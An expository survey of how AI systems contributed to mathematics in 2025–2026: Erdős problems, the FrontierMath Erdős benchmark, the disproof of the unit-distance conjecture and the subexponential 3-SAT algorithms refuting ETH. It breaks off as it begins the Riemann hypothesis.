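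5. For the remaining primes, pick $m$ at random between $M$ and $2M$, and let $k$ be about $c\log M$. A digit forces a carry with probability at least one third, so $m$ usually has at least on the order of $\log M/\log\log M$ carries. The number needed in step 3 is usually much smaller, on the order of $\log\log M$ at most. When $M$ is large, the probabilities of the exceptions, added up over all these primes, come to less than 1. Some $m$ therefore works for every prime at once.

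Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the Lean proof. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then worked with ChatGPT to turn it into ordinary mathematics and checked the text by hand.

The literature search found similar results but no earlier solution. In 2015 Carl Pomerance had used the same idea about carries to show that, for each fixed $k$, $m+k$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ for almost all $m$. The new proof lets $k$ grow and handles a more complicated divisor. When forum participants asked Pomerance about it, he replied that he could adapt his old argument to get a similar result, using a lemma identical to step 3, and he soon wrote this up. AI systems also solved Problems 729 and 401 within a week, and people then noticed that changes to the same proof would settle both. Tao called Problem 728 a milestone, while noting the feedback after the first attempt and the similar results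 already in print. The proof is a good example of a capable mathematician's routine work, and the most delicate human contribution was deciding what the question was.

### A competition problem and a new approach

Problem 397 concerns the numbers $\binom{2m}{m}$ that also appear in Problem 728. Erdős asked whether a product of some of them can equal a product of others in only finitely many ways, when all the values of $m$ are different. The answer is no. For every whole number $a\ge 2$, let $c=8a^2+8a+1$. Then

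$$\binom{2a}{a}\binom{4a+4}{2a+2}\binom{2c}{c}=\binom{2a+2}{a+1}\binom{4a}{2a}\binom{2c+2}{c+1}.$$

The identity can be checked using the fact that replacing $m$ with $m+1$ multiplies $\binom{2m}{m}$ by $2(2m+1)/(m+1)$. After cancellation, both sides equal $(16a^2+16a+3)/(4a^2+4a+1)$. An AI solution appeared in January 2026, but the question matched a problem from China's 2012 team-selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which strong school students had faced under exam conditions. The model may have seen a solution in training, and even if it had not, the problem was much easier than its place on a list of open research questions suggested.

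Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether the sum of $1/(a\log a)$ over a primitive set is at most about 1 if all its members are very large. According to Physics World, people had worked on the problem for 60 years without success when Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem's statement.

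The solution uses a random walk that starts at a large number and keeps moving to smaller divisors. From $n$, the walk moves to $n/q$, where $q$ divides $n$ and is a power of a prime $p$, with probability $\log p/\log n$. These probabilities add up to 1. From 12, for example, $q$ can be 2, 4 or 3, and $\log2+\log2+\log3=\log12$. Each new number divides the one before it, so the walk can visit a primitive set at most once, and the chances of visiting its members add up to at most 1. If the starting point is chosen suitably, the walk's chance of visiting a large number $a$ is close to $1/(a\log a)$, which gives the bound.

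The proof combines two familiar tools: random walks and the weights $\log p$, which come from a function that number theorists have used since the nineteenth century. Experts saw the combination as a new approach, and it led to further results. Quanta Magazine reports that Price and Barreto wrote a paper on the problem in May 2026 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others. Price says that he cannot verify such proofs himself. He gives a proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot, asks it for errors, and repeats this until the result looks workable. Barreto then helps him find a mathematician to check it.

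### Aletheia and AlphaProof Nexus

To measure a success rate, Google DeepMind gave its agent Aletheia 700 problems in December 2025, all listed as open on Bloom's site. Experts would have taken too long to read 700 proposed proofs, so an AI verifier first narrowed them to 212. Feng and colleagues report that their team could clearly grade 200 of these. Of those, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. Only 13 correctly answered the problem as he intended it.

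Those 13 include both new and old mathematics:

- In two cases, Aletheia completely solved a problem for which the team found no earlier solution. Problem 1051 is one of them.
- In two more, it solved part of a problem with several parts.
- In four, Aletheia worked out a solution and people later found one in the literature. Problem 397 belongs here.
- In five, Aletheia identified an existing paper that contained the solution.

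The rate of new results, including partial ones, was therefore 4 in 700, or about 0.6 percent. The 50 misread statements are as informative as the successes. A person who found a three-line solution to a famous open question would suspect a misprint, but Aletheia and its verifier accepted the interpretation that made the problem easy.

A second DeepMind team required proofs in Lean so that people would not have to check them. Its agent, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and DeepMind staff had by then written in Lean. It resolved nine, or 2.5 percent, at a cost the team puts at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which lists sequences such as the primes along with observations about them.

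Lean guaranteed the nine proofs, but people still had to compare each formal statement with the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) reviewed each one in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The nine statements belong to seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. The agent unambiguously solved four (Problems 26, 125, 152 and 846). Bloom's site also marks Problem 741 as solved, but the answer depends on the definition of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. The agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138. Adamczewski and Bloom also regard the mathematical importance of the 492 sequence conjectures as uncertain.

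### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had earlier criticized people for treating his list as a benchmark, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and in the attention they have had. Many that AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with simple changes to well-known methods. In August 2026 he chose a harder set for a benchmark he created with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI. It consists of 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems. If a person settled any of the 68, the result would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then. They include the unit-distance problem, which the next section covers.

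The design addresses several complaints about the evidence that Tao made in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He said that companies announce successes but not failures, that they often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians guided the model, and that it can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had compared different models on the same problems. In their test, every model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has Lean, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access or human help. It must prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and the comparator tool described earlier checks the result. A model can therefore succeed even if the conjecture is false, whereas on a list that asks for a particular object,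 it can't succeed if the object doesn't exist.

They tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, at costs of $218 and $247. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none. At GPT-6 Astra's success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, including failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405, which was over the $300 budget. The model was able to exceed the budget because they had metered it at too low a price.

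They then made further, less systematic attempts with the same model and larger budgets. These brought the total to five conjectures, at a combined cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of $n$ positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of $2^n$? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 |
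| 74 | However strict the limit, can a graph need infinitely many colours if each finite piece becomes two-colourable after removing very few edges? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Do the pairwise sums of $n$ whole numbers always involve many more than $\log n$ different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Does a graph with $n$ vertices and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contain every tree with $k$ vertices? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
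| 571 | For every fraction from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable graph that one can avoid only up to about that power of $n$ edges? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his "first serious problem". The powers of two have the required property. For example, the subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} all have different sums. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has the property, and it is better because its largest number is 7 rather than 8. The best general construction before GPT-6 Astra's kept the largest number to about 0.22 times $2^n$. The model proved that any positive number, however small, can replace 0.22 if $n$ is large enough. Its proof does not establish how large $n$ must be, although Bloom thinks a little more work would do so.

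The proof for Problem 548, known as the Erdős–Sós conjecture since 1962, is short. Suppose the graph has $m$ edges. List its $n$ vertices in some order, and count the later vertices that are joined to the first one. Summed over all $n!$ orders, this count is $2m(n-1)!$, because each edge contributes once for each of its two ends. The model proves by induction that, for any given tree with $k$ vertices, the same total is at most

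$$(k-2)\,n!+C.$$

Here $C$ counts the cases in which the vertices from the first one up to its neighbour contain a copy of the tree, with a chosen vertex of the tree placed at the first vertex. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, $C$ is zero, so $2m(n-1)!\le(k-2)\,n!$ and hence $m\le(k-2)n/2$. A graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree. The limit can't be lowered, because a graph made of separate groups of $k-1$ vertices, with every pair in a group joined, has exactly $(k-2)n/2$ edges and contains no tree with $k$ vertices.

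Mathematicians had proved many special cases of this conjecture, and the general proof uses only counting and induction. A famous problem can evidently stay open because everyone overlooked a fairly simple argument, as Adamczewski and Bloom warn in their account of the benchmark. Bloom considers the proof for Problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects people to need some time to understand it.

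The score may understate the models' mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument but exhaust its budget while writing it in Lean, especially if the argument uses standard theorems missing from Lean's library. However, more money did not help much with the other conjectures. GPT-6 Astra never resolved 63 of them. Adamczewski and Bloom gave it two to five full attempts at 56 of those, and all 172 attempts failed.

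That changed within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by October 29. Many of the new solutions came from a collection of several hundred papers, produced by a stronger internal model, that OpenAI released on October 6. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

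The release covers far more than Erdős problems, and OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, about 63 percent are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. The full solutions cover about 6 percent of all the problems attempted. By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. The 6 percent is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3 percent, because the problems and budgets differ, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

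### Does more autonomy still mean easier problems?

Scientific American reported that AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column between October 2025 and early 2026, mostly through literature search. Tao keeps a wiki of AI contributions to the problems, sorted by how much people contributed and whether anyone found earlier literature. The June 2026 counts given earlier, 116 for collaborations and 57 for AI alone, come from this wiki. Tao cautions against using them to rank AI systems, because the problems differ enormously in difficulty and people seldom report failed attempts.

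In January 2026 Tao saw that the more AI had contributed to a solution in the record, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. The solutions AI had found entirely by itself were short and mostly used standard techniques. Next came cases where AI improved an existing solution, for instance by completing a partial result. In moderately complicated and novel solutions, AI had worked closely with people and supplied key calculations or steps. The most difficult papers were still mostly human work, and AI had helped with code, references or pictures.

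Problem 728 fits this description, but the description was out of date by the spring. GPT-5.4 Pro solved Problem 1196 given only its statement, and people then extended its idea. OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture in May. With no mathematical guidance, GPT-6 Astra settled Problem 1 and the Erdős–Sós conjecture, both of which specialists had failed to settle for more than 60 years. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. By then, an AI working alone could solve problems that in January would have been left mostly to people. The choice of problems still matters, since about three quarters of Bloom's 68 remained unsolved at the end of October.

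People now do more of their work before and after the proof. Bloom and the site's users first settle what an ambiguous question means, and someone has to understand the answer afterwards. Wouter van Doorn, one of the site's most active contributors, told Quanta Magazine that most of the ideas in his recent papers came from AI, and that his own versions of the proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read. Bloom worries about papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked but no person has read or will read. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more because he sees no point now that AI can do it.

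## Two widely believed conjectures refuted: unit distances and 3-SAT

In 2026 AI systems refuted two conjectures that most specialists believed, one about distances between points in the plane and the other about how fast a computer can solve logic problems. Both conjectures had been stated precisely for decades, so the systems could start looking for a proof or a disproof immediately. The first refutation is an infinite family of point sets and the second is an algorithm, and each needed a proof that it has the claimed properties. The Jacobian counterexample, by contrast, is a single object that a reader can check by hand.

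### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A 5×5 grid with neighbouring points one unit apart has 40 such pairs. The same grid has 48 pairs that are a knight's move apart, at distance $\sqrt5$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt5$ makes those distances 1, so 25 points can form 48 unit distances.

In a large grid, a distance that occurs in many directions gives many pairs of points at that distance. A typical point has 8 other points at distance $\sqrt5$, 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$ and 32 at distance $\sqrt{1105}$. The numbers under the roots are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of points. Erdős used this to show that $n$ points can have at least $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ unit distances, for some constant $c>0$. The extra exponent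 $c/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every $\delta>0$, the number of unit distances stays below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ is large enough.

Erdős also proved an upper bound of about $n^{3/2}$ on the number of unit distances. It follows from the fact that two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so no two points can both be at distance 1 from the same three points. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the bound to about $n^{4/3}$ in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since. For a million points, ignoring constant factors, their bound allows a hundred million unit distances.

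On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed $\delta>0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof and their separate opinions of it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They report that the model wrote the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the exposition with OpenAI's coding agent.

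### From grids to number fields

Treat the grid point $(a,b)$ as the complex number $a+bi$, where $i^2=-1$. Then 5 splits into two factors, $5=(2+i)(2-i)$, and dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{2+i}{2-i}=\frac{3+4i}{5}.$$

This number has length 1, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. If we add it to any point, the point moves by exactly distance 1.

This suggests a construction that starts with many numbers of length 1 sharing a common denominator and takes all points with that denominator in a large disc. Nearly every point then has one partner at distance 1 for each of these numbers. There are 12 such numbers with denominator 5 and 36 with denominator 65. But the points with denominator 65 are 169 times as dense as those with denominator 5, so the number of points grows much faster than the number of partners per point.

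Erdős's construction stays in one number system and uses more and more primes. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. It used number fields, which are made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions so that one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide. With only $i$ added, the prime 17 splits into one mirror-image pair of factors, $4+i$ and $4-i$. If we also add $\sqrt2$, each of these factors splits again, giving two pairs. A suitable prime $p$ in a larger field gives $f$ pairs, where $f$ is half the field's degree, a measure of its size. Each pair has $k+1$ options, so we can build numbers of length 1 from $(k+1)^f$ combinations, and the denominator stays at $p^{2k}$ however large $f$ becomes.

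A larger field also makes it harder to pick out a finite set of points. The numbers $a+b\sqrt2$, with whole $a$ and $b$, come arbitrarily close to one another, so any disc contains infinitely many points of the field's grid. The construction therefore uses several versions of each number. For example, replacing $\sqrt2$ with $-\sqrt2$ turns $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$ into $1-\sqrt2\approx-0.41$. Each number has $f$ versions, not counting mirror images, and we keep only the numbers whose versions all lie in a disc of radius $R$. This set is finite, and one version of each number gives its position in the plane.

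In the fields that the model used, a number that has length 1 in one version has length 1 in all of them. Adding it moves every version by distance 1, so points that start a little inside the window stay inside it. Both the number of points and the number of unit distances are then exponential in $f$. For some constants $A$ and $B$, the set has at most $A^f$ points and at least $\tfrac12B^f$ pairs at distance 1. Since

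$$B^f=(A^f)^{\log B/\log A},$$

the number of unit distances is at least of order $n^{\log B/\log A}$. If $B>A$, the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, and the conjecture is false.

Two costs could keep $B$ below $A$:

- In a large field, the factors of $p$ are usually not numbers. They are ideals, which number theorists use as substitutes for missing factors. Ideals fall into a finite number $h$ of classes, and two ideals in the same class differ by an actual number. By the pigeonhole principle, at least $(k+1)^f/h$ of the combinations share a class, and these yield the numbers of length 1.
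- The field's counterparts of the whole numbers may spread out as the field grows, which leaves fewer points in the window. The field's discriminant measures how thinly they are spread, and it also limits $h$.

The proof therefore needs fields of unlimited degree whose discriminants grow no faster than a fixed number to the power of the degree. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to get them. The symmetries of a growing chain of fields form a group, which can be described by generators and relations. By their theorem, a group of the relevant type with $d$ generators is infinite if it has at most $d^2/4$ relations. Alon and colleagues give an example in which only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 may contribute to the discriminants before $i$ is added, and the prime 101 has to split completely. The group then has five generators and at most six relations, which is below the limit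 of 25/4, so the group is infinite and the chain of fields never ends. The discriminant of each field is at most 510,510 to the power of its degree.

Both losses per version are now fixed, so we can make $B>A$ by choosing $k$ large enough. In this example, $k$ is about $7.6\times10^{17}$ and the exponent is about $1+6.24\times10^{-38}$. The extra factor $n^\delta$ reaches 2 only when $n$ has about $5\times10^{36}$ digits. Alon and colleagues wanted a short proof, and any positive $\delta$ refutes the conjecture.

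The model's own argument used many primes, each once, and needed a more delicate choice of fields. Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed that a single prime is enough. Anthropic has an independent disproof with a weaker bound.

### What the nine mathematicians thought was new

Most of the proof's ingredients had already been published. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built infinite chains of fields in which infinitely many primes split. Coding theorists had used such chains to design codes and sphere packings. Alon and colleagues regard the use of fields of ever higher degree as new, along with the two lemmas that turn those fields into points in the plane.

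Sawin explains why an expert might have given up on number fields. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick another field, keep it fixed and let the disc grow. This gives the same bound as Erdős's for every field, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in fields of bounded degree and failed. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out.

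Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find the construction: time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove something Erdős had long believed, confidence that other number fields could help, and enough knowledge of class field theory to recognize that the necessary fields exist. Few people would have had all of these. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if someone had assembled the nine authors a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's solution. She adds that nobody had a particular reason to do so.

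Tim Gowers proposes a measure of difficulty that clarifies this disagreement. He asks how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof, and how long the hints would be. For this problem, his first hint is to look for a counterexample, and his second is to generalize the known construction. A third, suggested by Sawin, is to try fields of growing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and that the list for Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances, a related problem, would be much longer. The first hint is only one bit, but it is valuable because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Wood's imagined group would have received that hint with its assignment, while the model had to choose the direction itself. Arul Shankar observed that most of the model's written reasoning was spent trying to build a counterexample.

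Shankar concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas", but Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Both descriptions fit the proof. The model connected two distant fields and tested a belief that few people had tried to refute, but it needed no new concept. Gowers would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a person had written it.

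We learn less about geometry from the construction than we probably would have from a proof of the conjecture. Gowers first misheard the news as a proof and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding one without deep insight. Bloom was also somewhat less surprised when he heard this. He thinks the result shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but that it brings no powerful new geometric tools. Sawin sees serious obstacles to using the same idea for distinct distances or for unit distances in three dimensions. But Gowers does not expect theory-building to remain exclusive to humans. He guesses that AI will soon also be very good at formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

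### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem gives a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition, or clause, joins at most three variables or their negations by "or", and a solution has to satisfy every clause at once. For example:

$$(x\lor y\lor z)\land(\lnot x\lor\lnot y\lor z)\land(x\lor\lnot y\lor\lnot z)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". Setting $x$ to true and $y$ to false satisfies all three clauses, whatever $z$ is.

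With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments to try, but better algorithms skip most of them. In August 2026, *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gave the record as about $1.307^n$ steps, or $2^{0.386n}$. For 100 variables, that is roughly $4\times10^{11}$ steps instead of $10^{30}$. Decades of work had lowered the number multiplying $n$ in the exponent, but not to zero.

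In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, states that for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Refuting it requires an algorithm that runs in time $2^{cn}$ for every $c>0$, though, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) explains, this could in principle be a different algorithm for each $c$. A single algorithm that runs in time $2^{o(n)}$ achieves more, because $o(n)$ stands for a quantity whose ratio to $n$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the same algorithm works for every $c$.

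OpenAI and Anthropic each released such an algorithm in late October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow, gives OpenAI's running time. Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, it is

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The $O$ hides a constant. If we set it to 1 and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is the following fraction of $n$:

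| Number of variables $n$ | Exponent divided by $n$ |
|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ (65,536) | 1 |
| $2^{64}$ | 0.75 |
| $2^{256}$ | 0.5 |
| $2^{1024}$ | about 0.31 |
| $2^{65536}$ | about 0.06 |

The fraction eventually drops below any given $c$, which is enough for a refutation. But it drops extremely slowly, and with the real constants, no computer could store a problem large enough to benefit. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that on general 3-SAT problems, Anthropic's proved bound first beats the best older algorithms at about $2^{2.2\times10^{12}}$ variables. Improvements to the details bring this down to about $2^{8.6\times10^{9}}$. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound tries every assignment whenever there are fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and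 clauses.

### How Anthropic's algorithm works

Both algorithms count the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one. Majdoddin describes how Anthropic's method turns the count into a sum over a network of $K$ nodes, in which every pair shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of its strings. The task is to multiply the $K$ table entries for each possible choice of strings and add up the products.

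Each node can represent some of the clauses. Its table has a 1 for each setting of the shared bits that satisfies those clauses and a 0 for every other setting. A product of entries is then 1 exactly when all the clauses are satisfied, so the sum of these products is the number of solutions.

With three nodes, the sum is

$$\sum_{x,y,z}A(x,y)\,B(y,z)\,C(z,x),$$

which one can compute by multiplying the matrices $A$ and $B$ and combining the result with $C$. If each string has $N$ possible values, trying all choices takes $N^3$ steps, and Strassen's method for multiplying matrices takes about $N^{2.807}$. The difficulty is to save much more when there are many nodes.

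In an equivalent form of the sum, each node keeps its own copy of the shared bits, and an equality test checks that the copies agree. For a single bit, the test is

$$[x=y]=\tfrac12\bigl(1+(-1)^x(-1)^y\bigr).$$

Each of the two terms splits into a part that depends on $x$ and a part that depends on $y$, so it separates the two nodes. But two terms for each bit are no cheaper than trying both values of the bit. Anthropic's algorithm handles a whole set of connections at once:

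1. It rewrites the product of their equality tests as an exact sum of terms with plus and minus signs. A term does not have to separate all the nodes. There only has to be some cheap order for working it out, and different terms can use different orders.
2. For each term, it merges groups of nodes, which leaves a smaller network of the same kind.
3. It applies the same procedure to the smaller network, and continues until the remaining network is small.

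Majdoddin measures the running time by the exponent per shared bit, which is 1 for trying every choice. Each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes $K$ that the method can handle and divides this exponent by $\sqrt2$. For example, going from 16 nodes to 256 and then to 65,536 takes two levels and would halve the exponent, although the actual savings begin only with vastly larger networks. Squaring $K$ doubles $\log K$, so the exponent falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log K}$. This produces the square root in the running time, which is $2^{O(m/\sqrt{\log m})}$ for a formula with $m$ clauses.

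A formula may have many more clauses than variables, so a preparatory step called sparsification replaces it with a collection of formulas that have fewer clauses. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had developed sparsification years earlier. This step weakens the final bound by the additional factor $\log\log n$.

According to the provenance note for Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Hexagon, the site that hosts the paper, says that humans understand "some parts" of it. Both companies also produced Lean proofs. OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, and Szeider checked that the formal statement expresses the intended result.

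People soon found easier arguments. Fortnow's October 28 post links to simpler versions by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary refutation. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore constructions. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to work with Ryan Williams to study OpenAI's refutation of their hypothesis.

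### What happened to the results that assumed ETH

Researchers had used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard. They typically translated 3-SAT into the other problem, which showed that a fast algorithm for that problem would contradict ETH. These arguments are still valid, but they assume ETH, which is false. Fortnow points out that their conclusions could still be true.

Some consequences of ETH are now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set, which asks for a large group of vertices with no edges between them, among the problems for which its results also give an algorithm running in time $2^{o(n)}$ on graphs with $n$ vertices. Swapping edges and non-edges turns this into the problem of finding a large clique, a group in which every pair is joined, so that can also be done in time $2^{o(n)}$. ETH had implied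 that it takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some $c>0$.

The new algorithms remove the support for other conclusions without refuting them. ETH implied that nobody can find a clique of a given size $k$ much faster than by trying all groups of $k$ vertices, which takes about $n^k$ steps. A stronger hypothesis, SETH, concerns clauses with more than three variables and states that the savings over $2^n$ vanish as the clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH, so it is false too. Many researchers had relied on it for problems with much faster algorithms. For example, it implied that nobody can find two perpendicular vectors in a list of $n$ much faster than by comparing all pairs.

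They also help little with many other hard problems. The best algorithms for Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem still take about $2^{n/2}$ and $2^n$ steps, because translating these problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same is true of problems that require a connected solution. A natural encoding of connectivity uses about $n\log n$ variables, which makes the exponent in the new running time roughly $n\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$, worse than $n$.

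Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. They replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, or SH, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. The new algorithms don't come close to that, because dividing $n$ by $\sqrt{\log n}$ saves less than dividing it by any fixed power of $n$. If a translation turns a formula of size $s$ into a problem of size about $s^b$, then SH rules out algorithms for that problem with an exponent of $n^{1/b-\varepsilon}$:

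| Problem on $n$ vertices | Time that ETH excluded | Time that SH excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph with three colours | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Finding a round trip through every vertex of a planar graph | $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Mapping one graph to another so that edges go to edges | $2^{o(n\log n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |

This repair can't recover the last row, because SH is too coarse to distinguish $n$ from $n\log n$ in an exponent. SH is also unproved, and much of the case for such hypotheses is that many people have tried and failed to find faster algorithms. In an old draft about why people believe hardness conjectures, published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch listed such failures as the first reason but noted that they are "not mathematical evidence".

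### How original was the 3-SAT algorithm?

The unit-distance proof used established tools to answer a question from another field. Anthropic's algorithm also draws on mathematics from a distant field. The references for the algorithm include works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system in which the result of a multiplication can depend on where the brackets are placed. The octonions are closely related to an identity that turns the product of two sums of eight squares into another sum of eight squares. A four-node version of the algorithm in Majdoddin's paper uses this identity.

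Majdoddin also tested whether the method was really new. The two established ways to evaluate such a network were to break the whole sum into products of simple pieces or to merge the tables in a single fixed order. With three nodes, the new method gives nothing beyond the first. With four nodes, every method of either kind needs at least $N^4$ steps, while the new method needs about $N^{3.93}$, a figure that rests on two recent preprints about matrix multiplication. Combining signed sums with a separate order for each term is therefore more powerful than either established approach alone. Majdoddin, who worked with Claude models on the paper, named the combination "Signed Network Sums" and formally defined it.

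This is better evidence of a new method than anything in the unit-distance proof, where the main surprise was that existing number theory applied at all. Mazor and Pass's paper does little to weaken that evidence. They needed only 18 pages and elementary tools, but they already knew that ETH was false, which in Gowers's terms gave them the most valuable hint. The refutation also does not look like one lucky run. Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent, and *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites OpenAI's preprint with an original date of October 17, one day after Claude found its algorithm.

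## The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory: one fixed statement, one that needed definitions

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Less than four weeks later, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Both results concern Millennium Prize problems, and computers checked both proofs. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, but the claim that a quantum theory "exists" has no definite meaning until someone lists the conditions the theory must satisfy.

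### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

For a complex number $s$ with real part greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\cdots$$

Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number except 1, and in 1859 he conjectured where it equals zero. It does so at −2, −4, −6 and every further negative even number, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part ½:

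$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\ne1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}s=\tfrac12.$$

The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate, the integral of $1/\log t$, is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

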